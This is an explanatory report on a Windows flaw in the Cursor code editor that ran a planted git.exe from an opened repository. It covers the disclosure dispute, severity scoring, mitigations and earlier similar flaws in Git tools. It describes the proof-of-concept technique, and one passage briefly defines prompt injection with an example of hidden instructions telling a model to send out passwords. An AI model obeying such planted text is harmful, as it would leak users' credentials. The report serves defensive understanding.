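# Mindgard's July 2026 disclosure of an unpatched vulnerability in the Cursor code editor

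## What happened, and who are Cursor and Mindgard?

Cursor is a code editor with built-in artificial intelligence. When a developer opened a folder containing a malicious program named git.exe, Cursor's Windows version ran the program without asking. The security firm Mindgard discovered this flaw on December 15, 2025 and reported it privately to Cursor the same day. Mindgard published the full details seven months later, on July 14, 2026, in a blog post titled *Cursor 0day*. It had seen no fix by then and argued that publication was the only protection left for users. Cursor responded the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, saying that the report fell outside the scope of its program for rewarding security research. In August 2026, the company updated that response to say that it had fixed the flaw and that users should install version 3.13.25 or later. According to Cursor,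 those versions no longer run the malicious program when a developer opens the folder.

The fix was announced in August but may be older. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reported on July 28 that Cursor had silently patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard went public.

### Editors, repositories and program files

Developers write software as source code, which is text that a computer turns into a running program. A code editor is roughly a word processor for source code, but it also starts other programs in the background to check, search or compare the code. One of these is Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Git keeps a history of the versions that developers save, so they can see who changed a line, undo the change, or combine the work of several people.

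A repository is a project folder whose files and history Git manages. Developers publish repositories on sites such as GitHub, and anyone can download a complete copy of a public one, which is called cloning. Developers routinely clone strangers' repositories to try out a tool, look into a bug or read how somebody else solved a problem. The workspace is the folder open in the editor, which after cloning is usually the repository itself.

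On Windows, a ready-to-run program is normally a file whose name ends in ".exe", and Git's is git.exe. Anyone can give any program that name, so the name alone doesn't show who wrote the program. A repository can hold such files alongside its source code because Git will store any kind of file.

Because of the flaw in Cursor, opening a folder on Windows was enough to run a program from it. A developer who opens a cloned folder to see what is in it expects only to read the code, which is close to harmless even if a stranger wrote it. Security researchers call the flaw's result arbitrary code execution, which means that an attacker's program runs on the victim's computer with the victim's own permissions. The program can read, copy or delete any file that the victim can.

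On a developer's computer, those permissions put source code, SSH keys and cloud tokens at risk, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to a remote server without a password. A cloud token is a string of characters that a cloud provider accepts as proof of who is sending a request. Besides the personal documents and passwords found on an ordinary office laptop, a thief who breaks into a developer's laptop may get access to the servers that run a company's product, and may be able to secretly change code that the company later sends to its customers. The damage depends on what the developer keeps on the machine and how much the employer lets one set of keys open.

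### The vocabulary of disclosure

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when it becomes known or when attackers first use it. The name means that the vendor has had zero days to prepare. That doesn't fit this case well, because Cursor's head of security had answered Mindgard's emails in January 2026, six months before the post with "0day" in its title. Mindgard's use of the term is based instead on users still having no fix to install, as far as Mindgard knew.

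In coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a flaw report it privately to the vendor and publish after a fix or a deadline both sides agreed on. In full disclosure, they publish all the details whether or not a fix exists. Users then learn what to guard against, but attackers learn about the flaw at the same time. Mindgard wrote that it prefers coordinated disclosure and called full disclosure "the nuclear option".

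Many vendors encourage private reports with a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Cursor runs its program on HackerOne, a platform that receives and sorts such reports for vendors. At the time of Mindgard's report, the program was open only to invited researchers. The scope determines what the vendor will pay for, so a report can fall outside it and still describe a real flaw that the vendor ought to fix. Much of the later argument between Cursor and Mindgard was about this distinction.

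Cursor had published 33 security advisories when The Hacker News checked on July 15, 2026, and none covered Mindgard's finding. A security advisory is a vendor's official notice of a flaw, the affected versions and the fix, normally published once the vendor has accepted that the flaw exists. People who manage hundreds or thousands of company computers rely on these notices to decide what to update and how fast.

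The Cursor vulnerability is recorded as CVE-2026-63093 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a unique number so that people and tools can identify it consistently. The record, VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), went online on July 17, three days after Mindgard's post; "RCE" stands for remote code execution. VulnCheck is a security company authorized to issue CVE numbers. Its record lists the product's maker, the operating system, the affected version, the type of weakness and two severity scores, and it names Mindgard as the finder.

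A vendor does not have to agree before such a record appears. For this one, VulnCheck cited Mindgard's post, Cursor's home page and its own notice. The record makes the flaw easy to look up but adds little independent evidence to what Mindgard had already published.

### Cursor, its owner and its new name

Anysphere, Inc. makes the editor, though nearly everyone, including the company, uses "Cursor" for both the firm and the product. Anysphere built Cursor by forking VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, which means it copied the published source code and developed that copy separately. Because a fork's code diverges from the original over time, a flaw in Cursor does not necessarily exist in VS Code.

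Anysphere's main addition was AI. According to Cursor's own short history, the product began by completing the next few lines of code and now offers "AI teammates" that can take on real work. These are usually called agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, editing files and running commands as they go. As The Hacker News pointed out, the flaw involved no agent or AI model at any step between opening the folder and running the planted program.

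Mindgard said Cursor had more than 7 million active users, over a million of them daily, as well as over a million paying users, and was used by more than 50,000 companies. These figures include people on macOS and Linux, which the flaw never affected, so the number of people exposed must have been lower than the 7 million total. Nobody has published a count of Cursor's Windows users.

During the months Mindgard waited for an answer, Cursor was being sold to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had moved into AI in February 2026 by buying xAI, the maker of the Grok models. In April it announced a partnership with Cursor to develop AI models for coding. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026). Before that, Cursor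 had reportedly been seeking investment at a valuation above $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026).

SpaceX announced on June 16, days after its debut on the Nasdaq stock exchange, that it had chosen to buy Cursor. *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*, a Reuters report by Soni and Sophia, described an all-stock deal. The purchase closed on August 14. At closing, Cursor's shareholders received about 389 million SpaceX shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026).

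When Mindgard published on July 14, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor but did not yet own it. Anysphere was independent throughout the seven months of private reporting. Its notice of the fix is dated only August, so it is unclear whether the notice came before or after SpaceX took ownership.

Mindgard asked in its post whether the sale had distracted Cursor from its users' safety. The dates only partly support that suspicion. According to Mindgard's timeline, Cursor left requests for an update unanswered on February 16 and March 3, weeks before the partnership became public. Talks may have started earlier, and a company growing that fast has other distractions.

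SpaceX's AI division announced on November 30, 2026 that Cursor would become Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) and *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) both reported the change within days. Reports from the summer call the division xAI or SpaceXAI, and by November it appears as SpaceXSI. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detail on what changed. The desktop application is now called Grok Build but keeps its old logo. SpaceXSI says it rewrote the program from scratch, and the new window for managing agents no longer depends on the inner workings of VS Code.

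The new name can confuse readers of older sources, because SpaceX already had a different product called Grok Build. That product was a coding agent for the terminal, the text window in which developers type commands. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed the model Grok 4.5 as available "in Grok Build, in Cursor on all plans", naming the two separately. In a post quoted by tbreak (2026), Cursor also listed them as separate products to improve on the day the sale closed. As late as September 2026, xAI's GitHub page used the name only for the terminal agent.

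Statements about "Grok Build" from September 2026 or earlier therefore refer to a different program from the one in Mindgard's report. The terminal agent is now a companion to the editor under the same brand, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) adds that the two share the software that runs Cursor's agents. Mindgard's post, the CVE record and the notice of the fix all predate the renaming and call the editor Cursor.

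### Mindgard and its interest in the story

Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, attacking customers' AI products to find their weaknesses. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, answered questions from The Hacker News about the flaw after publication. Aaron Portnoy, who wrote the post, had earlier run the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys reports of unknown flaws from independent researchers and passes them on to vendors. The Hacker News also credits him with building the first six Pwn2Own contests, in which hackers win prizes for breaking into popular products using previously unreported flaws. His years of receiving vulnerability reports make it less likely that the decision to publish was naive or hasty, though they don't show that it was right.

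Mindgard benefits from attention, and its post is also an advertisement. The page opens with an invitation to companies that are about to launch an AI product. Later, the post moves from Cursor's silence to a growing need for "specialized AI security testing tools", which Mindgard sells. The flaw is an odd example for that pitch, because Mindgard itself stresses that the attack needed no manipulation of an AI model, and this type of weakness was familiar long before AI editors existed.

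Mindgard's commercial interest is little reason to doubt the report's central point. Cursor never denied the behavior, and it said in its August update that a planted git.exe "no longer runs", conceding that it used to. The interest is a better reason to be careful with the post's rhetoric and looser numbers. Mindgard wrote in one place that Cursor had released more than 197 new versions since the report, and in another that more than 70 had been released, without explaining the difference. Most of what is public about the private correspondence also comes from Mindgard, though Cursor has confirmed one important part, admitting that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

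## What did the flaw let a repository do?

Code editors run Git to show, for example, which files have changed since the last saved version. Many use the copy of Git that the developer has already installed, as VS Code does according to Microsoft's documentation. Such an editor has to find git.exe on the computer before running it.

Cursor for Windows looked for Git in several places, including the workspace. If a repository had a file named git.exe in its top-level folder, Cursor ran that file as though it were the real Git. According to VulnCheck's CVE record, this happened when the editor started and again on a recurring timer. The developer didn't have to use any of the editor's Git features.

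VulnCheck writes of "remote attackers" because the file can reach the victim over the internet. An attacker only has to publish a repository and wait for somebody to clone it, or persuade them to. The planted program ran when the developer opened the folder in Cursor, not when they cloned the repository. The record describes this as happening "without any user interaction", but lists a user's action as necessary in its severity ratings. These are consistent if the description means that no click is needed after the folder is open.

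Cursor added that the file had to be named exactly git.exe and sit in the project root. An attacker can easily meet both conditions, because they decide what goes into the repository and what to call it. But they can't control whether the person who clones it uses Cursor on Windows.

### Asking for a program by name

VulnCheck classed the flaw as CWE-426, "Untrusted Search Path", in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of programming mistakes. Software with this weakness looks for a helper program in a place where an attacker can put files. The Hacker News distinguishes the weakness from the attack, binary planting, in which somebody puts a malicious program where the software will find it.

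One program can start another by giving its full location, such as the git.exe inside the Git folder under Program Files, so no search is needed. It can also give only the name, "git", in which case some piece of software searches a list of folders and uses the first match. This works well unless someone has put a malicious program with the same name in a folder that is searched before the one containing the real program.

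On Windows, the list of folders searched can include the working directory, the folder in which a program is currently operating. By default, Windows checks that folder before the system folders that ordinary users can't change. Editors often make the open project the working directory because Git uses it to determine which project a command applies to. If the project came from a stranger, the search may reach the stranger's files before the installed copy of Git.

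Windows also has a setting that excludes the working directory from the search, and a program can turn it on for itself. macOS and Linux normally don't search the working directory, which may be why Cursor said the flaw did not affect them.

### The Calculator test

To demonstrate the flaw, Mindgard renamed the Windows Calculator to git.exe and put it in the root of a test repository. Calculator is a traditional choice for such demonstrations because it is harmless and everyone recognizes it. When the researcher opened the repository in Cursor, Calculator appeared. More Calculator windows opened while the project stayed open, though the researcher had not started any of them. An attacker would use a different program, which might show the victim nothing.

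Mindgard used Process Monitor, a Microsoft tool that records what programs do on a Windows computer, to establish what had opened the calculators, since a screenshot of them couldn't prove it. The log line Mindgard published, from April 30, 2026, shows Cursor.exe successfully starting the git.exe file inside the test repository. This rules out the researcher or another program having started it.

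The log line also includes the command that Cursor passed to the file, `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`. According to adamj.eu's *Git* (2023), this command prints the full location of a repository's top folder from anywhere inside the repository, which is useful to an editor. The command shows that Cursor was treating the planted file as Git. The file was actually Calculator, so it opened instead of printing a location.

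Mindgard published one log line, so the evidence for repeated runs is the screenshot and Mindgard's description of it. Neither gives the interval between runs. An unrelated bug report on Cursor's forum, *Agents Window*, about a panel that wrongly came up empty, shows how often the editor can call Git. In a log from June 22, 2026, that one Windows user posted there, the same top-folder command appears ten times within two seconds of startup. Another user counted 78 Git calls of a single type in one working project during one session, with a refresh every few minutes.

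Those users had the real Git, and it is not known which of these calls, if any, used the unsafe search. Any call that did would have given a planted program another chance to run, which would also explain why the calculators kept opening.

Mindgard does not say whether the test computer also had the real Git installed. If it did, Cursor ran the planted file instead of the real program. If it did not, the test shows only that Cursor would run a planted file when it could not find the real Git, which would make the flaw less serious for most developers. I expect that a computer used to test Git repositories had Git installed, and the Windows search order also makes it likely that the planted file took priority.

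The basic finding has support from outside Mindgard. HackerOne reproduced the flaw in January 2026, according to Mindgard's timeline, and Cursor has since conceded that a planted git.exe used to run.

### Did Cursor search the folder, or did Windows?

Mindgard's post describes Cursor trying several locations as part of its "path resolution logic", which sounds as if Cursor's own code listed places to look, including the workspace. But when The Hacker News asked, Mindgard's founder Peter Garraghan said it was more likely that Cursor had requested "git" by name and let Windows search for it. He said Mindgard had not verified this.

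Garraghan reasoned that the log shows a process being created, which points to CreateProcess, the Windows function for starting programs. If a program gives that function a bare name, Windows searches the working directory. This is plausible but weak evidence, because a program could do its own search and then call the same function. The logged command begins with the bare word "git" instead of a full path, which fits Garraghan's explanation. That isn't conclusive either, because the calling program supplies this text, and it need not match the path of the file that runs.

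The search can also happen in a layer of software between the application and Windows. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-46334* (2025) describes such a case in Git GUI, a graphical program for using Git. Git GUI relies on the programming language Tcl, which on Windows always includes the current directory when it looks for a program. The user had to choose a menu item before anything ran. Cursor's flaw may not have worked the same way, but the case shows that programmers can end up with an unsafe search they never wrote.

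The best support for Garraghan's view comes from Cursor. When a customer asked on the company's forum whether the editor had changed how it finds Git, Cursor replied that it had, and that Windows "no longer performs executable discovery in the opened folder" (*Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, 2026). Read literally, this means that Windows used to do the searching. But this is a short answer to a customer that doesn't describe the old code, and an employee could easily have written "Windows" to mean the Windows version of Cursor.

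The planted program runs on the developer's computer whether Cursor's code added the workspace to a list of places to look for programs or left out a program's full location. The difference affects how one judges the mistake, because a reviewer could see the workspace being added, while a missing location is much easier to overlook, particularly for a programmer who mostly works on macOS or Linux.

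### Did the flaw come from VS Code?

Garraghan was more confident about the behavior's origin, telling The Hacker News that VS Code does not do this and that Cursor introduced the pattern after forking it. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of VS Code that confirms this. Microsoft says VS Code uses the installed Git, but that describes how the editor should work and doesn't establish what happens when a repository contains a file with the same name.

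The command in Mindgard's log could have come from code that Cursor inherited from VS Code or from code that Cursor wrote. The Hacker News noted that Microsoft's documentation describes VS Code running the same check for a repository's top folder.

Some indirect evidence supports Garraghan. In May 2026, Windows users of Cursor 3.4.17 complained that the editor had stopped recognizing valid repositories. Cursor's staff replied in *Cursor stopped recognising git repositories after an update* (2026) that Cursor's source control panel was running some Git commands without the right working directory. VS Code's Git extension still worked in the same editor. Cursor therefore had at least two sets of code that called Git, one of which was its own.

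The June log in *Agents Window* also shows the editor checking a copy of Git at its full path under Program Files on startup. So at least part of Cursor was finding Git safely while other parts ran Git separately, roughly as one would expect if Garraghan is right. But these users were reporting a different bug in later versions, and their logs don't show which code started Mindgard's calculator. I think his account is probably correct, but anyone relying on it to call VS Code safe should test VS Code.

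### An ordinary flaw in an AI product

Many reports about the security of AI coding tools involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. For example, an attacker might add a comment to a source file instructing the model to send them passwords. Success depends on how the model responds, and the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

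Cursor started the wrong program because of how it looked for Git. No model or agent took part, so an editor without any AI could have had the same flaw. Mindgard ruled out memory corruption, in which an attack makes a program overwrite its own data.

The editor itself started the program without involving the model, so even a model that refuses every malicious instruction would not have helped. Neither would a setting that requires permission before an agent runs a command.

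AI may still have contributed indirectly to the flaw. Cursor's agent features added more code that calls Git, as the forum reports show, and each new piece of code that starts a program could get the search for that program wrong. But nobody has shown that the faulty code belonged to those features.

### Which versions did Mindgard test?

Mindgard's last dated test, on April 30, 2026, used Cursor 3.2.16. Mindgard published its post 75 days later, when the current version was 3.11, released on July 10. It wrote that the flaw was still present in the "latest tested version" but didn't name that version next to the claim, so a reader could easily take it to mean the latest version available. When The Hacker News asked, Garraghan confirmed that Mindgard had tested nothing newer than 3.2.16.

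Elsewhere in the post, Mindgard claims more than its test supports. It wrote that the vulnerability "remained present" through more than 70 versions, but its evidence stops in April. Showing that version 3.11 was still vulnerable on the day of publication would require a later test by somebody else. In its first public response, on July 15, Cursor said that the issue "affects Windows only" and mentioned no fix. The present tense and the lack of any mention of a fix hint that the flaw was still there, but Cursor may have been describing the report without having checked its newest release.

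VulnCheck's CVE record lists only version 3.2.16 as affected, while its separate notice lists 3.2.16 and all earlier versions. At least some earlier versions were affected, since Mindgard found the flaw in December 2025 and HackerOne reproduced it in January. But the notice's range probably goes too far back if Cursor introduced the flaw after forking VS Code, and nobody has said when the flaw was introduced.

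These details matter because companies often use software that compares the versions on their computers with CVE records. A tool that followed this record strictly would flag 3.2.16 and pass every other version, including older ones with the same flaw. It would also pass 3.11, but only because the record does not cover it.

A customer whose company had stopped using Cursor internally after the disclosure opened the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*. The company's own testing on "a recent build" suggested that a planted git.exe no longer ran, even with Workspace Trust, the setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode, turned off. The customer did not give a version number, so the test can't show which release was the first to be safe.

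## How dangerous was it, and how could users protect themselves?

Cursor and Mindgard agree on what the flaw did but not on how likely it was to harm users. In its July response, Cursor wrote that "narrow preconditions" limited the practical risk. The developer had to be using Windows and open a folder that already had a malicious git.exe in its root. Mindgard wrote that the flaw had "critical impact" because an attacker only needed a developer to open a project.

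The Hacker News sided with Mindgard. It argued that getting the planted file onto a computer is easier than it sounds, because the victim only has to clone a stranger's repository, and "developers and their agents do it all day". The attacker needs no earlier access to the machine, and an agent can clone a project without anyone looking at its files. The Hacker News gave no figures for how often developers open strangers' repositories, though few developers would dispute that it is routine.

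Cursor's conditions limit how many people any one malicious repository can harm. They do much less to discourage an attacker, who can publish a repository for everyone and loses nothing when a Mac user clones it. Cursor could have made a better argument by pointing out that the file is easy to see. A program called git.exe looks odd in a project's top folder, which is the first thing a visitor sees on a site like GitHub. But that only helps people who check the file list and know what doesn't belong there.

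### Malicious repositories aimed at developers

Attackers were sending malicious repositories to developers before Mindgard's disclosure. In the best-known campaign, Contagious Interview, they pose as recruiters and ask job seekers to download a project as a coding test. The security company Palo Alto Networks described the campaign in 2023 and linked it to North Korea, and it continued into 2026. In January 2026 Jamf, which makes security software for Apple devices, reported a version that abused VS Code. After the victim opened the project and agreed to trust its author, a settings file in the repository ran the attacker's commands.

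Other attackers publish a repository and wait for people to find it. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky described GitVenom, a campaign that had put hundreds of fake projects containing malicious code on GitHub. One posed as a tool for managing Bitcoin wallets through the messaging app Telegram.

These campaigns make Cursor's precondition look realistic, since attackers do get developers to download and open hostile projects. None of the campaigns is known to have used the git.exe flaw, and attackers had other methods, some of which also worked on Macs. Somebody who believes they are taking a coding test will often run the project anyway, so the flaw would have helped the attacker little. It was most dangerous to careful developers who read a stranger's code before deciding whether to run it, because opening the folder in Cursor on Windows was enough to run the attacker's code.

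### The severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. VulnCheck scored the flaw 8.8 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under the newer version 4.0. Both scores fall in the "High" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. The two versions use slightly different criteria, which VulnCheck rated as follows.

| Component | What it records | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
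| Attack vector | Where the attacker can attack from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Defenses the attacker has to get around | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | Special conditions on the victim's system | Not used | None |
| Privileges required | Access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | Required | Passive |
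| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into a separately protected system | Unchanged | Not used |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Harm from reading, changing or blocking data | High for all three | High for all three |
| The same three on other systems | Harm beyond the vulnerable system | Not used | None for all three |

The narrow preconditions in Cursor's argument hardly affect the score. VulnCheck scored attack requirements as "None", a component that Rapid7 (2023) describes as recording the dependencies an attack needs to succeed. VulnCheck evidently did not count the planted file as a dependency, presumably because the attacker supplies it. The restriction to Windows does not lower the score either, because VulnCheck rated the Windows version of Cursor.

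User interaction affects the vulnerability's CVSS score. Mindgard wrote that the attack involved "no clicks, prompts, approval dialogs, or warnings", but CVSS counts opening the folder as user interaction. Version 3.1 offers only "None" and "Required" for this metric, so VulnCheck had to choose "Required".

CVSS version 4.0 splits "Required" user interaction into passive and active. Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* describes passive interaction as typically involuntary, such as a routine login, and active interaction as deliberate, such as turning off a security feature. A developer opens a folder on purpose but does not knowingly agree to run a program from it, so "passive" fits well and comes close to what Mindgard meant.

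The arithmetic behind the version 3.1 score shows how much this choice matters. Each answer has a fixed numerical weight, and the weights go into two parts, impact and exploitability:

- Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, because all three kinds of harm are high.
- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. The last four numbers are the weights for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction.

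The sum is about 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8, a "High" rating. The final weight is 0.62 because the user has to open a folder. If no user interaction were necessary, that weight would be 0.85 and the score would be 9.8, which is "Critical".

VulnCheck's choice of "Network" as the attack vector is easier to dispute. Under CVSS 3.1, tricking somebody into opening a malicious document in a local program is normally a "Local" attack, even if the document came from the internet. Opening a malicious repository in an editor looks much the same. With "Local", the attack vector's weight in the exploitability formula falls from 0.85 to 0.55, and the score falls to 7.8. That is still high, so the choice affects how the flaw ranks against others more than its severity category.

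In another respect, the scores may understate the damage. VulnCheck rated the harm to other systems as none because the flaw itself gives an attacker control only on the developer's computer. But an attacker who found SSH keys there could use them to enter a company's servers, and neither score includes that harm.

### CISA's assessment

A CVSS severity score describes how bad an attack would be and how hard it is to carry out. It does not measure how many people are exposed or whether anyone is attacking them, according to the *User Guide* from FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS. FIRST warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk, and *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, repeats that warning.

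The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a different method, which sorts flaws by how soon an organization should act. On July 17, 2026, CISA added its assessment of the Cursor flaw to the CVE record, judging that a proof of concept was public, attackers could not automate the attack, and the technical impact was total.

In its guide to this method, CISA (2022) defines a public proof of concept as published attack code or a well-known way of exploiting the flaw. Three days earlier, Mindgard's post had described how to exploit the flaw. CISA did not choose the next level up, "active", which requires reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw. CISA stresses in the guide that this judgment covers only the time of the analysis and does not predict what attackers will do later.

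"Not automatable" means that an attacker cannot reliably automate at least one of the steps from finding victims to running code on their machines. CISA did not say which, but a person has to open the folder, and an attacker cannot scan the internet for laptops running Cursor as they could for vulnerable web servers. The flaw was therefore poorly suited to a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. An attacker could still automate the publishing of malicious repositories.

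"Total" impact means an attacker gains complete control over the software's behavior or can read all the information on the system. The planted program had this impact because it ran with the developer's permissions.

CISA's guide combines these answers with the importance of the affected software to an organization's work and to public well-being. For a flaw with the Cursor flaw's three values, it recommends one of the following:

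- If the importance is low or medium, the organization should update on its normal schedule, watching more closely for changes in the medium case.
- If the importance is high, it should update sooner than normal.

The most urgent category, "Act", is only for flaws that attackers are known to be using. The guide is for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, so a software company whose developers all use Cursor on Windows might reasonably be stricter. CISA's three answers still support a less urgent response than the 8.8 score alone would suggest.

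### Did anyone use it, and how many people were exposed?

No attack using this flaw is publicly known. Soon after the disclosure, Gridinsoft's *Cursor git.exe Flaw* noted that the public report demonstrated a proof of concept but documented no active malware campaign. The CVE record also contains no evidence of an attack.

This is mildly reassuring, but an attack would have been easy to miss. A victim whose cloud token was stolen might never connect the theft to a repository they had looked at weeks earlier. Security companies often detect attacks on web servers from suspicious traffic, but here the traffic could be an ordinary download from GitHub.

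The same problem limits the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that somebody will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-63093* lists an undated score of 0.006, or 0.6%, higher than about 44% of scored flaws. Shodan is a search engine for internet-connected devices, and it takes the score from FIRST, which calculates it. The score is consistent with the lack of known attacks but adds little evidence, since EPSS predicts only attacks that somebody notices.

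The number of people exposed is also unknown, because nobody has published how many of the 7 million users Mindgard cited are on Windows. To illustrate with hypothetical shares, about 2.3 million people would have had the affected edition if a third of those users were on Windows, and 3.5 million if half were.

Even an exact count of Windows users would not show how many were at serious risk, because someone who opened only their employer's own projects was much safer than someone who tried unfamiliar tools every day. It would also leave out people who could be harmed indirectly, such as a company's customers if an attacker stole the keys to its servers from a developer.

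### Updating

Updating comes first because no other measure removes the flaw. Cursor tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Companies should compare the installed version with that number directly instead of relying on a vulnerability scanner, which could miss some vulnerable versions. Shodan's list of affected versions starts at 0.50, but neither it nor the CVE record includes any version after 3.2.16.

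Updating Cursor does not undo an earlier attack. Anyone who finds an unexplained git.exe in the root of a project they opened with an older version should assume it ran. Deleting the file is not enough, because the program may have copied keys or installed something else. The safest response is to disconnect the computer, have it examined, and replace its passwords, SSH keys and cloud tokens from another machine.

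Updating Cursor also does not fix flaws in other tools that handle repositories. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a repository's Git settings run commands through seven AI coding agents. Four had no fix when the article appeared in September. Pogorelec's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) reported that the Git project fixed six flaws in Git in November. One let a malicious repository run code during a recursive clone, which also downloads the other repositories that a project includes. Some precautions against unfamiliar repositories are therefore worth keeping after the update.

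### Blocking the file on company computers

For companies that could not update, Mindgard recommended AppLocker or Windows App Control, two Windows features that let administrators decide which programs may run. A rule can block any file named git.exe in developers' project folders. The installed copy of Git is normally under Program Files, so it keeps working.

Such a rule is narrow enough to be practical. Developers often build and run their own programs inside project folders, so blocking every program there would stop them from working. But the rule protects only the locations it lists. A rule written for the usual projects folder would not cover a repository unpacked in the Downloads folder.

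Administrators should also test the rule before relying on it. Mindgard's example path begins with %USERPROFILE%, the standard Windows shorthand for a user's personal folder. AppLocker uses its own shorthands and does not support that one, so an administrator who copied the example could create a rule that blocks nothing.

Mindgard advised against blocking the file by its hash, a fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so an attacker can easily put a slightly different program in every repository, and a list of known bad hashes would miss each new one. Blocking by location and name is better because this attack depended on both.

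A more precise rule would block git.exe only when Cursor tries to start it from a project. Mindgard wrote that Windows has no general built-in rule of this kind, so companies usually need endpoint detection and response software, which monitors what other programs each program starts. Cursor recommended Workspace Trust, but Mindgard had not tested whether that setting stopped the attack.

### Disposable machines

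Mindgard told individual users to open untrusted repositories only in a virtual machine or another disposable environment until a fix was available. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A planted program that runs there can damage the simulated computer but normally can't reach the files on the real one, and the user can delete the virtual machine afterwards.

Mindgard also suggested Windows Sandbox, a simple version of this that erases its contents when the user closes it. Microsoft includes it in the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not in Home, which many individual users have. Home users would need separate virtual machine software.

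A virtual machine protects developers only if it contains nothing valuable. If they copy their SSH keys into it or give it access to their personal folder, the planted program can reach those files. It also makes sense to clone the repository inside the virtual machine, since flaws like the one Git fixed in November can let code run before an editor opens anything.

### Checking a folder first

The simplest precaution is to look through a project before opening it in the editor. Gridinsoft advises keeping Cursor closed and inspecting the folder in File Explorer or a text-only viewer. The Hacker News reported similar advice from the security company Cymulate for both cloned repositories and unpacked archives. Files named git.exe, node.exe, npx.exe or where.exe don't belong in a project's root, because Windows keeps the real where.exe in a system folder and developers install the other three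 programs outside their projects.

File Explorer hides the ".exe" ending by default, so the planted file may appear as "git", with whatever icon the attacker chose. Showing file name extensions makes it much easier to spot. A developer also has to repeat the check after downloading changes to the project, because they could add such a file.

This is the weakest of the four measures because someone has to remember to do it every time. It helps someone who occasionally opens an unfamiliar project, but a company with hundreds of developers can't count on all of them to check, and an agent that clones a repository on its own may not check at all.

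## Was this kind of flaw already known in Git tools and AI coding tools?

This kind of flaw was already known in both. Researchers were planting a renamed copy of Calculator in repositories in 2020, and the makers of at least five Git tools have since fixed flaws much like Cursor's. In June 2026, a month before Mindgard's disclosure, the security company Cymulate reported the same weakness in four AI coding tools, including Cursor's command-line tool.

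Mindgard cited this history against Cursor in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026), its reply to Cursor's July response. It wrote that the industry had "consistently assigned CVEs, issued security updates" and settled on one kind of repair. In Mindgard's view, this had already established who is responsible.

### A search rule from 1979

The unsafe search is older than Windows. In 1979 the Bourne shell, which ran typed commands on Unix, looked for programs in the current folder before the system's own folders, as Cox (2021) recounts in *Command PATH security in Go*. Grampp and Morris warned in a 1984 paper that an attacker could leave a malicious program in a folder so that an administrator who typed a common command there would run it instead. Nearly all Unix systems eventually dropped the current folder from the default search, but MS-DOS and then Windows always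 searched it. PowerShell, Microsoft's newer command shell, does not, which Cox took as an apparent admission that the old rule was a mistake.

Some programming languages, including Go, Python and Tcl, followed the Windows rule when one program starts another.

### Five Git tools

Git LFS is an add-on that stores a repository's large files on a separate server. In *Attack of the clones*, the company Blaze Information Security describes watching GitHub's desktop program clone a repository. Process Monitor, the tool Mindgard later used, showed Git LFS running a git program from inside the new copy. GitHub paid Blaze a bounty through HackerOne, but the CVE number went to Dawid Golunski, who had apparently found the flaw a few days earlier.

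GitHub's *Git LFS can execute a Git binary from the current directory* (2022) attributes the flaw to Go, which searched the current folder first when looking for programs on Windows. GitHub fixed Git LFS anyway, but according to its *GHSA-cx3w-xqmc-84g5*, the first fix was incomplete and a second was needed. GitHub also wrote a small library that finds programs without looking in the current folder. The library's description, *A Go module that provides a stabler alternative to exec.LookPath()*, calls Go's old behavior a security vulnerability.

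Blaze soon found a gap. GitHub's command-line tool used the new library, but it also relied on Git Credential Manager Core, a Microsoft program that handles developers' logins and did its own search for programs. According to MITRE's *CVE-2020-26233*, the credential manager could run a planted git.exe during a recursive clone. In *Attack of the clones 2*, Blaze traced this to a Windows utility that lists every match for a program's name, including any in the current folder, so a repair had to reject matches from that folder.

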